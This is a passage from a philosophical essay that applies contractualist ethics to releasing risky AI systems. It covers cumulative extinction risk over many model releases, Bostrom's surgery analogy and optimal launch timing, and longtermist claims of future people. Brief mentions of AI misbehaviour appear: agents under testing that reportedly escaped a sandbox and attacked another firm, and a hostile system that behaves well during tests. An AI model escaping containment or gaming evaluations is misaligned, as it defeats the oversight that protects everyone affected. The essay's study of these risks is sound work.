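| Expected deaths if everyone is at risk | 8,000 | 400 million |
| Each healthy person's complaint against release | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
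| Each patient's complaint against withholding | almost 10 | 9.5 |
| Ex ante view, one complaint at a time | Release | Release |
| Ex post view with discounting | Release | Release |
| Limited aggregation, discounting before relevance | Release | Depends on whether 0.5 is relevant to 9.5 |
| Francis's view | Withhold | Withhold |

The 5 per cent column is alarming because a contractualist who looks only at the strongest complaint would risk eight billion lives to save a thousand patients, or even one. A patient's complaint is stronger than a healthy person's at any risk below 50 per cent. People who die in a catastrophe also lose their children and everything they have worked for, but counting this helps only a little. Those losses would have to make their deaths nineteen times as bad as a patient's before their complaints outweighed the patient's at 5 per cent.

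Frick can avoid this problem by appealing to his reasons of well-being, as he did in the large mine. Limited aggregation gives the sensible answer at 5 per cent if a complaint of 0.5 is strong enough to count, because eight billion such complaints total 4 billion points, while the patients' complaints total 9,500. On the scale used so far, 0.5 is a quarter of the loss of a leg, so it may or may not be strong enough.

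Francis would withhold the system at both the one-in-a-million and the 5 per cent risk, since he lets a small risk of death count against a certain one. At one in a million, the healthy people's claims come to 80,000 points and the patients' to 10,000, so he would release it only if there were more than 8,000 patients. Häggström is more hesitant about this kind of sum. He accepts that 8,000 expected deaths is "an awful lot of corpses" for one product, but multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss reminds him of Pascal's Wager, the argument for believing in God because an infinite reward outweighs any odds. He therefore gives the calculation serious weight without treating it as decisive. Contractualists who refuse to add complaints avoid Pascal's problem, because they never multiply a probability by more than one person's loss. But they would have to allow the release even at a 5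 per cent risk, since each healthy person's complaint would still be weaker than that of a patient facing certain death.

### One release or a hundred

Häggström also discusses a shortcut from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development her "Faust parameter". Aaronson gave his own as 2 per cent, arguing that other dangers threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström won't name a figure for himself, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

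He warns that the risk would accumulate if companies applied such a limit to each new model. GPT-6 and GPT-7 would each be allowed a 2 per cent risk, as would every new version of Claude, Gemini and other models. After 35 releases at that level of risk, the chance that humanity had survived would be 0.98³⁵, or 49 per cent.

The same thing happens with risks that sound negligible. If each of a hundred releases has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance that one of them does is

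1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

The calculation requires each release to carry a 0.05 per cent risk given that the earlier ones did no harm, but the releases can be related. If the only danger were a flaw that all hundred systems shared and that would do harm at once, a harmless first release would mean the others were safe, and the total risk would stay at 0.05 per cent. That assumption seems too hopeful when each system is more capable than the last.

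Someone who weighs each person's expected gains against their expected losses will mostly reach the same verdict whether they judge the releases together or one at a time. Suppose the hundred releases together raise everyone's rating from 9.8 to 10. The series gives each person an expected rating of 9.51, below the original 9.8, so it should not go ahead. The average release adds 0.002 points but carries an expected loss of about 0.0049, so it should not go ahead either. The verdicts differ when a developer credits each release with the benefits of the whole programme, or tests each one against a fixed limit.

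For believers in limited aggregation, judging each release separately also gives a different verdict from judging the whole series. Suppose each release saves one known patient. Everyone else's complaint against a single release is 0.005, which is probably too small to count against a death. Their complaint against the whole series is 0.49, which perhaps does count, and then eight billion people's complaints easily outweigh those of a hundred patients. This is Horton's corridor of buttons again, except that every button endangers the same people. An ex ante contractualist could say of air travel that nobody's own risk ever became large, but here everyone's does.

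Contractualists have a principled reason to judge the series of releases, because they assess principles, and a principle that permits this release permits others like it. The principle would also have to cover what companies do before a release, because the danger can begin before the public gets access. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked another firm, Hugging Face.

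A 2 per cent limit on the total risk from a hundred releases would allow each release a risk of about 0.02 per cent, less than half the risk in the example. The limit would have to cover the whole industry, because if ten companies each kept the total risk from their own releases to 2 per cent, the combined risk would be about 18 per cent.

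## Bostrom's surgery argument: whether AI risk is a good gamble for people alive now

In the example of the AI release, people could look forward to lives rated 9.8 out of 10 if the developer held its system back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who became known for warning that AI might destroy humanity, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that holding back is much more dangerous than that. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die within decades. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom thinks a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, is a better comparison than Häggström's taxi driver, who risked healthy passengers to save five minutes.

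Bostrom adopts what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations to other work. He doesn't present the argument as a contractualist one. But if it succeeds, a developer could tell every living person that the gamble was in her own best interest, as Frick's authorities told the children.

### Forty years or 1,400

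Bostrom's simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence at once or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

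(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so when *x* is below 97 per cent.

The general formula uses the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (m0) and after a successful launch (m1), and the quality of life without it (q0) and with it (q1). Launching is the better bet when

*x* < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0).

If the yearly risk of death never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so 40 years corresponds to m0 = 0.025. The highest acceptable risk then depends on what a successful launch would bring:

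| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

These limits apply to someone with 40 years left. A newborn in a rich country has about 80, so her limit in the 1,400-year case is about 94 per cent, and a patient with five years left has a limit above 99 per cent. If the choice is now or never, a launch with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone gives every living person a higher life expectancy. Someone who accepts the ex ante Pareto principle and measures prospects in expected years must therefore launch. Few people would, which suggests that the principle, the measure or the now-or-never choice is wrong. Bostrom has told critics that he uses the model only to show when life expectancy rises, and that he doesn't claim a 97 per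 cent risk is acceptable.

With a smaller gain, people's interests diverge. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. The average person's limit is 33 per cent. The newborn, who would go from 80 years to 100, has a limit of 20 per cent, and the patient, who would go from five years to 25, has a limit of 80 per cent. A launch at a risk of 30 per cent would improve the average person's prospect and worsen the newborn's.

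### Waiting for a safer launch

A more realistic choice is when to launch, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*, and this risk falls at a continuous rate *r*. In Bostrom's model, a person's expected remaining years if the launch happens at time *t* are

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−m0·*t*)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0·*t*) × (1 − *p*·e^(−*r*·*t*)) ÷ m1.

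The first term is the years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400. His solution amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + *r*). If a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk, this gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | 50% |
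| 5% | After 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | After 3.9 years | 3% |

Waits are longest when research moves at a moderate pace, because slow research is hardly worth waiting for and fast research is soon finished. In this model, decision-makers who repeated the calculation every year would eventually launch, because the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it. One critic had worried that they would postpone the launch for ever. But Bostrom warns that if the people who decide are never old or sick, each new group may have its own reasons for delay.

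He then changes the assumptions one at a time. In the 10 per cent row, discounting future years by 3 per cent a year lowers the acceptable risk to 15 per cent and lengthens the wait to 11 years, because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 25 per cent and the wait falls to under seven years. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the acceptable risk would be 34 per cent, because it would still make sense to wait for a better chance of reaching that life.

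Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this by raising lifespan to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics, so that each extra year has less value than the one before. This lengthens most of the waits somewhat, and in the now-or-never model it lowers the limit from 97 to about 93 per cent.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests during the pause can show whether to launch or keep waiting. He assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to the risk it poses, so the most dangerous systems fail most often. If a hostile system recognises tests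 and behaves well during them, as Häggström fears, the pause is much less useful.

Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. For example, it could come too early, push the work towards less careful countries or become permanent. For reasons like these, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Who gains by waiting

Suppose we can launch now at a 20 per cent risk or in ten years at a 5 per cent risk, and a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years of life.

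| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy young adult | 1,120 years | 1,330 years |
| Bostrom's average person, with 40 years left | 1,120 years | 1,045 years |
| Patient with five years left | 1,120 years | 184 years |

Launching now gives everyone 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. The young adult is almost certain to be alive in ten years, so she does better by waiting. The patient has only a 14 per cent chance of living that long.

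Neither option is best for everyone, so the ex ante Pareto principle doesn't apply, and the developer can't tell each person that it acted in her interest. The ex ante contractualist compares the young adult's complaint against launching now, which is 210 years, with the patient's complaint against waiting, which is 936 years. The contractualist must therefore favor launching now, even if only one such patient exists and everyone else is young and healthy.

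The verdict for the average person depends on the doubtful assumption that people with 40 years left have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. Most people with decades left are unlikely to die in the next ten years. If about 8 per cent of those now alive die in that time, waiting gives an average of about 1,230 years of life, compared with 1,120 from launching now. For the same reason, if the risk is falling by 10 per cent a year, launching today makes sense only once the risk is down to about 6 per cent, instead of 19. In this example, a utilitarian who cared only about people now alive would therefore wait, while the ex ante contractualist would launch for the patient's sake.

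Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict. He says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving priority to the worse off therefore usually favours speed. The exception is his "full cup" view, on which years beyond about seventy add little to a life. The old then gain little from superintelligence while the young risk losing their normal span, so the best launch date is much later.

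Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Even if the view were right, it wouldn't help a contractualist who wants to delay the launch. If years after seventy counted for nothing, a dying 85-year-old would have no complaint against delay, but a ten-year-old with five years to live would still lose more than 35 expected years from waiting. A healthy 20-year-old would lose only about eight expected years from an immediate launch.

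The strength of the patient's complaint depends on how far superintelligence would extend life. Suppose the young adult has 60 years left and a successful launch adds the same number of years to everyone's life.

| Years a successful launch adds | Young adult's complaint against launching now | Patient's complaint against waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 20 | 12.0 years | 12.5 years |
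| Enough for a life of 1,400 years | 210 years | 936 years |

If the gain is ten years, the contractualist should wait, and if it is twenty, the complaints are almost equal. So the case for an early launch depends heavily on the prospect of very long lives, for which there is no direct evidence.

The argument depends much less on everyone getting the treatments, and critics have doubted that everyone would. If the choice is between launching now and never, a person with 40 years left gains from a launch with a 20 per cent risk of killing her as long as she has at least a 0.74 per cent chance of getting treatments that would give her 1,400 years to live. If the treatments would add only 20 years, she needs at least a 50 per cent chance.

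Other critics objected that superintelligence is not the only way to save people who are dying now. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. For a contractualist, this could resolve the conflict. Suppose ordinary research, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems, raised the patient's chance of surviving the next ten years to 90 per cent. Waiting would then give her about 1,206 expected years, more than the 1,120 from launching now, and would be better for the young adult too.

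### The people who die during a delay

Under Steuwer's method of discounting, the ex post contractualist has an even stronger reason to launch now than the ex ante contractualist has, because people also die if the launch is delayed. Someone whom an immediate launch would kill loses up to 1,330 expected years, so her discounted complaint is at most 0.2 × 1,330 = 266. If the world waits ten years, some people will certainly die in the first few days. Each of them loses a 0.8 chance of 1,400 years, a complaint of 1,120 that needs no discount. A stricter ex post view, which counts only nearly certain harms, would also favour launching at a 20 per cent risk but would forbid it at 97 per cent.

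Both kinds of contractualist face a worse problem when the delay is shorter. Suppose a launch today carries a 20 per cent risk of human extinction and a launch tomorrow only 10 per cent. A patient who will die tonight loses 1,120 expected years if the developer waits, while everyone else loses 140 each if it launches today. If we compare complaints one at a time, the developer must launch today and accept twice the risk of extinction for one patient's sake. No real cure would arrive overnight, but if treatments become available a fixed time after the launch, any delay will mean that somebody who would just have survived to receive them dies first.

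A utilitarian waits until tomorrow, because the delay takes a total of about 190 million expected years of life from 170,000 people and gives everyone else more than a trillion. Francis also waits, because he lets even small risks of death count against certain death. Others who believe in limited aggregation must decide whether a complaint of 140 years is serious enough to count against one of 1,120 years. Frick can appeal to reasons of well-being outside contractualism. Suikkanen's proposal to count risks as well as harms only strengthens the case for launching, because the patient faced a greater risk than anyone else.

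Walen would judge by prospects only where people's claims align. If everyone would gain 1,400 years, their claims align in a choice between launching now and never launching. But governments and companies actually face a choice between launching now and waiting. People's claims don't align in that choice, so Walen's view doesn't let the developer appeal to each person's prospect.

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. In his model, a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of a random fifth of humanity. An ex ante contractualist who judges risks by expected years of life has to agree, since each person's prospect is the same in both cases. One critic asked whether anybody would accept the equivalent of the 97 per cent limit, killing 97 per cent of people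 at random so that the rest can live for 1,400 years.

Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers match. He added that equal chances would still leave people with very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians care about. The first answer seems right, but it also casts doubt on the surgery analogy, because a company that launches a dangerous system does more than allow it to go ahead.

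The second answer helps an ex post contractualist less than one might expect. If she counts losses in years, calling off the lottery would deprive a survivor of about 1,360 years, while holding it deprives an average victim of 40. To protect the victims, she has to say that losing an ordinary life is a heavier burden than missing out on an extremely long one. Zameska's reason for treating equal expected losses differently doesn't help her, because it concerns people who may not exist, and everyone in this example already exists.

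### Whose operation it is

A surgeon normally operates on a patient who has agreed, and if that patient refuses, others can still have their operations. A single AI launch exposes everyone to the risk at once. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks this suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He wants developers to have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

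Häggström also doubts that Bostrom has measured what people want. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95 per cent, or 20, or even 1. She would probably think the question absurd. An advocate of Bostrom's method could reply that such people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers acting on that reply unacceptably paternalistic. A contractualist has a further reason to resist the reply, since people can reject a principle because of their attachments as well as its effect on their lifespans.

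Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. Many people also care what happens after they and everyone they know have died, and a calculation confined to people already alive leaves out this concern for people not yet born.

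Several critics made that their main objection. One argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality. On Bostrom's figures, a person with 40 years left should accept a gamble with a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years and a 97 per cent chance of immediate death for everyone. If people in the Middle Ages had believed that an elixir offered those odds, they should have taken the gamble by the same model. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethics, and that it is useful to work out the implications of one part at a time.

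Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause", and thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that counts future people for later. The charge is partly fair, because although the paper is explicit about its assumptions, its conclusion says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. Bostrom replied to the complaint that his model ignores the patient's wishes by saying that one can analyse a patient's options to inform her choice without making it for her. That is true if the patient will make the choice, but a person whom a company enrols in the operation without asking can't use the analysis that way.

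### People who would rather not gamble

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a similar trade-off, asking when a society should stop using AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes one version in which rapid growth comes with a 1 per cent chance each year that AI ends the world. If people value consumption logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same to them, they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption. A risk of 1 per cent a year reaches that level in about 40 years, since 1 − 0.99^40 is 33 per cent.

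The result changes sharply if people are more averse to risk. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 1 for logarithmic preferences. In slides on a version of the model with a one-off risk, Jones (2025) reports that the acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent or less when the coefficient is 2 or 3, because the value of extra consumption then levels off towards a ceiling. In a summary of the model, Houlden (2024) gives one such ceiling as 7, measured in multiples of today's annual consumption. If a year of life at today's living standards is worth 6 on that scale, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. The limit would be lower still if people were going to get richer without AI. Jones finds that the acceptable risk stays low even if AI leads to a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosive.

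As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality. So someone can consistently refuse to take a 3 per cent risk of extinction for economic growth but accept a far higher one for rejuvenation.

Bostrom's own allowance for caution is mild. Someone who raises lifespan to the power 0.74 refuses to toss a coin between death and doubling her remaining 40 years, but accepts the toss if winning gives her 102 years, which many people would refuse. With an exponent of 0.1, the highest risk of death worth accepting in the now-or-never model falls from 93 to 30 per cent. To refuse a 1 per cent risk, as Häggström expects most people would, a person would need an exponent of about 0.003, and would then see almost no difference between 40 years and 1,400. More plausibly, she cares about something the calculation omits, or doubts that anyone can deliver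 the 1,400 years.

If cautious and bold people are both reasonable, the developer has to decide whose attitude to risk to follow. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, asks whether someone choosing for another person may use any rational attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to that person's. A doctor with one patient can defer, but a developer can't defer to everyone when a single launch affects people who disagree.

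Scharding, in *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), would permit only risks below the population's average tolerance. This made little difference for the vaccines. But suppose half of humanity would accept a 30 per cent risk for very long lives and the other half no more than 1 per cent. The average is 15.5 per cent, so a launch at 10 per cent would be permissible, although half the people would face ten times the most they would accept. Averaging attitudes seems hard to reconcile with justifying the launch to each person.

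Lara Buchak, whose theory of risk aversion Scharding draws on, has a stricter rule. According to *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), she holds that we may run more than a minimal risk on someone else's behalf only if we have reason to believe they would accept it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has noted that her reasoning is close to Scanlon's. Under Buchak's rule, a developer could not impose a 20 per cent risk on people it expected to refuse. Bostrom's patient could reply that she never agreed to be left to die either, and the rule doesn't explain why the people who refuse should prevail over her.

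Respecting everyone's attitude to risk can also lead to strange choices. Simon Blessenohl has argued that we must sometimes choose between an option that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse. Suppose that under the first option, cautious Ann gets 10 or 0 on a coin toss and bold Ben gets a certain 5. Under the second, Ann gets a certain 4.9 and Ben gets 9.9 or 0 on the same toss. Ann and Ben may both prefer the second option. Yet if we ignore who gets which amount, the second is worse however the coin lands. It gives them 9.9 and 4.9 instead of 10 and 5 on heads, and 4.9 and 0 instead of 5 and 0 on tails. Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, argues that an account based on people's complaints offers a way out of the dilemma.

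In the choice between launching now and waiting ten years, we can try letting each person's complaint reflect her attitude to risk. If we treat the 1,400 years as a fixed prize and the young adult squares her chance of getting it, as a cautious person might, her complaint against launching now rises from 210 years to about 360. If she raises the chance to higher powers, her complaint peaks at about 650, still below the 936 of a patient who goes by expected years. If the patient is equally cautious, the patient's complaint shrinks, and the young adult's becomes stronger at about the fifth power. That is extreme caution, so different attitudes to risk are unlikely to overturn the patient's claim. But they do undermine the developer's claim to be acting in everyone's interest, because a person who would reasonably have refused the gamble can say that the developer measured her interest by someone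 else's attitude to risk.

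## Malaria nets or extinction prevention: people who exist only if catastrophe is avoided

Bostrom's calculation left out everyone not yet alive, but contractualists find it hard to give future people much weight even when they try. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that in many decisions we should do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, reports their very conservative estimate that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. If so, a donation that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion adds 100,000 lives in expectation, which few other donations could match.

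In Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, the philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author consider a donor choosing between work of this kind and the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bed nets to prevent malaria. They argue that a contractualist should generally pay for the nets.

### The claim of someone who may never exist

Fischer and his co-author judge by prospects. If a net lowers a child's chance of dying by 1 in 500, and death again counts as a loss of 10 points, her claim to the net is 0.02. For extinction, they start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the worst man-made threat other than AI has a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity, and from a common assumption that efforts to reduce such a risk might remove a ten-thousandth of it. Those efforts would improve each living person's chance of survival by 1 in 300,000, so each person's claim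 to them is about 0.00003, 600 times weaker than the child's claim to the net.

A future person's claim is far weaker still, because any particular future person will almost certainly never exist. Rethink Priorities points out that a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so one couple could have about 700 quadrillion different children. If they have two, each possible child has a 1 in 350 quadrillion chance of being one of them, even if we already know who the parents will be. A programme certain to save humanity from certain extinction would therefore raise such a person's chance of existing by only 1 in 350 quadrillion. Adding up the claims of everyone who might exist would bring back the longtermist's enormous total, but contractualists don't add up claims.

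The argument is weaker where the danger is large and someone can do a lot about it. In the example, extinction work beats the nets if it raises each living person's chance of survival by more than 1 in 500. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive, the work would have to remove more than a fiftieth of that risk. Fischer and his co-author concede that work that effective would clearly win, but doubt that most people should think they can make so much difference. That doubt is reasonable for a donor, but a developer who withholds a system with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone satisfies claims of 0.5, 25 times as strong as the child's claim to a net.

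The donor's position is also less clear than the argument suggests. Someone who pays for 1,000 nets usually doesn't know who will sleep under them. If 50 million children need one, each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a net from this gift, and each child's claim falls to 0.0000004. The gift then beats extinction work only if the same money would lower the chance of extinction by less than 1 in 25 million. Rethink Priorities answers that several children are virtually certain to benefit, so giving the money is like picking people at random to receive nets. But the near-certainty that somebody will benefit is a reason for ex post contractualists, not ex ante ones. An ex ante contractualist could instead wait to compare claims until the nets reach a village, but would have to explain why that is the right moment.

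### Future people, whoever they turn out to be

One can also object that we owe a justification to the people of the twenty-third century, whoever they turn out to be, rather than to each possible person separately. Unless humanity dies out, there will certainly be some such people. Caspar Hare has defended an approach of this kind. Fischer and his co-author reply that contractualism is supposed to explain why we care about morality, and that most people don't care about justifying themselves to strangers in the far future.

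This reply seems weak. Contractualists don't excuse a driver who has no interest in justifying himself to pedestrians. If "a child on this street" is a good enough description of the person he endangers, "a person living here in 2250" may be too. In that case, the tiny odds of any particular person's birth no longer matter.

Curran's argument avoids this difficulty because it assumes that future people have ordinary claims. In Curran's case Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise certainly die or fund AI safety research. A hundred million people each face a one in a million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that chance. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, while treatment would save ten. Judged by prospects, each patient has a claim of almost 10 and each of the hundred million has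 a claim of 0.000005, so Arthur should treat the patients.

An AI catastrophe would strike everyone in the country or nobody, like the danger to New York in Francis's example. The research has a five in ten million chance of saving all hundred million people and otherwise saves no one. If each person's risk were independent of the others', an ex post contractualist would have to choose the research, since 50 people would otherwise die, but here there is no outcome in which it saves 50. Curran therefore discounts each of the hundred million complaints by 99.99995 per cent, which leaves 0.000005, the same figure as on the ex ante view.

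Curran thinks limited aggregation gives the same verdict. If a child is likely to choke to death on the far side of a dangerous road, a passer-by must cross to help her, despite a very small risk of being hit. Curran infers that tiny risks of death are not relevant to near-certain deaths, so we may not add them up to outweigh those deaths.

Someone could instead decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them for improbability. The hundred million could then all object to death, and their complaints would outweigh the patients' even after the discount. Curran replies with an example in which one person lives on a remote island. A new route over the island would shorten many flights but create a tiny chance that a falling aircraft kills her. If we ignore the improbability when we decide which complaints count, no number of travellers' hours can count against her death, and nobody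 may use the route. This is a good reply to the simple version of the proposal, but it doesn't affect Francis's view. On that view, the islander's claim would be too weak to stop the travellers' claims from counting.

### A volcano above a city

Curran admits that the argument could count against contractualism instead of against longtermism. *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in the city below. An engineering project would protect them, but the money could instead save Donald, a patient in another city who will otherwise die. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but each resident has only a weak claim to it because the eruption is so unlikely. Judging by outcomes instead of prospects doesn't strengthen these claims, since the eruption would kill everybody or nobody. Both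 kinds of contractualist must therefore save Donald. Most people, however, expect a government to guard against disasters of this sort.

Curran's first answer is to judge whole programmes rather than single projects. Protecting one city will probably save nobody, but a government that protected about 6,000 cities, each facing a separate 0.05 per cent risk, would have a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one. The strongest ex post complaint against abandoning the programme would then be 9.5. If that is close enough to a patient's 10 to count as equal, the millions in a threatened city outnumber the 6,000 patients who would go untreated because of the programme. The ex post view would then permit the programme while forbidding each project in it. The same feature of the view caused trouble in the case of air travel, where it permitted each flight but forbade a year of flying.

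Curran raises two problems for this answer. First, a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives also seems worth having, but a complaint of 7 is not equal to one of 10, so a contractualist would have to accept some aggregation to allow it. Second, a useless project can share in the justification of a good programme, as long as including it does little harm.

Curran thinks a similar defence of extinction prevention would need impractically many projects. A more basic obstacle is that there is only one humanity to save, whereas the cities are separate, so each new project there gives the programme another chance to save somebody. If humanity's total risk of extinction is 10 per cent, even a perfect programme has only a 10 per cent chance of having saved anyone.

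The second answer concerns why each chance is small. The engineering would probably work if the volcano erupted, so the project becomes more likely to save lives the longer it lasts. If the 0.05 per cent is a yearly risk, the chance of an eruption within a thousand years is 39 per cent. Most of the people the project then saves will be born after the engineers finish, so an ex post contractualist can sometimes favour the far future. Curran doubts that attempts to prevent far-off catastrophes also become more likely to save lives over time, because their low odds come mainly from our inability to control distant events.

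### People born after a catastrophe

Curran holds the size of the future population fixed for simplicity, but an AI catastrophe would change how many people live and who they are. If it killed everyone, nobody would be born afterwards. If it left survivors in poverty or under permanent control by machines, many people would still be born, but they would have bad lives.

The people born into such bad conditions may not have the clearest complaint, for a reason Derek Parfit identified. In his Risky Policy case, a community buries nuclear waste because doing so will raise its standard of living a little for a century. Many centuries later an earthquake releases the radiation, and thousands of people die at about 40 after lives well worth living. But a different energy policy would have changed where people worked, whom they met and when they conceived their children, so after a few centuries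 none of the same people would have been born. The victims would never have existed without the policy, and since their lives were worth living, it wasn't worse for them than the alternative. This is the non-identity problem, and it applies equally to people born after an AI catastrophe.

Kumar thinks the choice still wrongs the victims. A contractualist asks what anyone in a certain position has reason to object to, and a person living near the waste has reason to object to an early death, whoever she is. That objection doesn't depend on comparing her life with one she might have had. The contractualist must still compare principles, checking whether an alternative would burden someone else as badly, but giving up a century of cheaper energy is a small loss. Parfit had remarked that someone whose mother chose to conceive a child with a shortened life might be glad to exist and so waive any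 right against her choice. Kumar replies that the victims cannot wholly regret the decision but can blame the people who made it for showing too little concern for whoever would come later.

The size of the victims' complaint depends on how we describe them. Suppose the earthquake is certain to kill 5,000 of the 50 billion people who will live in the further future, and that each victim loses 5 points by dying at 40. Someone we describe only as a future person has a 1 in 10 million risk and a complaint of 0.0000005. A living person who would gain 0.01 points from the cheaper energy has a much stronger claim, so the community may bury the waste. If we describe the future person as one of the 100,000 people who will live near the site, her complaint is 0.25 and the policy is wrong. Kumar discusses the risk to people in the further future as a whole, but he also says that we should choose the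 group to suit our purpose and what we can know. The community knows where it is burying the waste, so he can use the narrower description.

Corey Katz would be harder to satisfy, because he wants to consider the reasons of the actual people involved. Each actual victim can reasonably object to an early death, but she also has to admit that no other policy would have given her a life. If the complaint has to be hers, it is hard to see how she could justify it. Kumar answers that her entitlement comes from her circumstances, which countless other people could have occupied. That makes the policy easier to condemn, but it also makes the wrong seem less personal. Kumar partly concedes this when he says that the victims' blame will be less personal than blame often is.

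Futures that contain fates much worse than death raise a further problem. Rethink Priorities grants that lowering one person's chance of fifty years of torture from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 could plausibly matter more than lowering another's chance of dying now from 20 to 10 per cent. On a simple expected-loss measure, that would require the torture to be more than 1,000 times as bad as death. Fischer and his co-author reply that a hostile AI that tortures people is very unlikely. They add that contractualists may ignore sufficiently small probabilities, because it would seem strained to tell a child with malaria that she must go without help because of such a tiny chance. But an ex ante contractualist who ignores small probabilities here needs to say where the threshold lies, since flying and vaccination also depend on very small risks.

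### Whether anyone can claim to be born

Extinction leaves nobody in the position Kumar describes. He assumes that the interests belonging to a standpoint do not include an interest in existing. If a community took the risky policy and nobody happened to be alive to suffer from it, he would say that the choice was wrong but wronged no future person. This oddly implies that an AI developer wrongs later generations if its system leaves them in misery, but not if its system kills everyone.

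Elizabeth Finneron-Burns accepts something close to this. She considers four reasons for thinking that human extinction would be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, destroy rational life and civilisation, cause pain or death to people now alive, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. So if everyone now alive freely chose to have no children and nobody minded, a contractualist would apparently have no objection to humanity dying out.

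In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) dispute the assumption behind this conclusion, which Frick also makes, that people who never exist cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. They argue that nothing inherent in either theory rules out such a claim.

| | Alive now | Born after a catastrophe that humanity survives | Never born because of extinction |
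|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with what would otherwise have happened to that person | Complaint | No complaint if the life is worth living | No complaint |
| Kumar's standpoints | Complaint | Complaint | No complaint |
| If people can claim to be born | Complaint | Complaint only if the life is not worth living | Complaint |

Accepting claims to be born creates a serious problem for contractualists. Suppose a couple would rather not have a child, and having one would make each of them 1 point worse off. If "their child, whoever it would be" can claim a life worth 10 points, the couple must have the child. If only each particular possible child has a claim, Fischer's arithmetic reduces that claim to almost nothing, in both the couple's case and the developer's. Zameska's distinction allows a compromise, since the standpoint of someone who may never exist is indefinite and could count for less.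 But contractualists would then have to make the claim weak enough to leave couples free not to have children and strong enough to matter when all of humanity is at stake, without adding up the claims of the people who would be born.

### Who could object to extinction by AI
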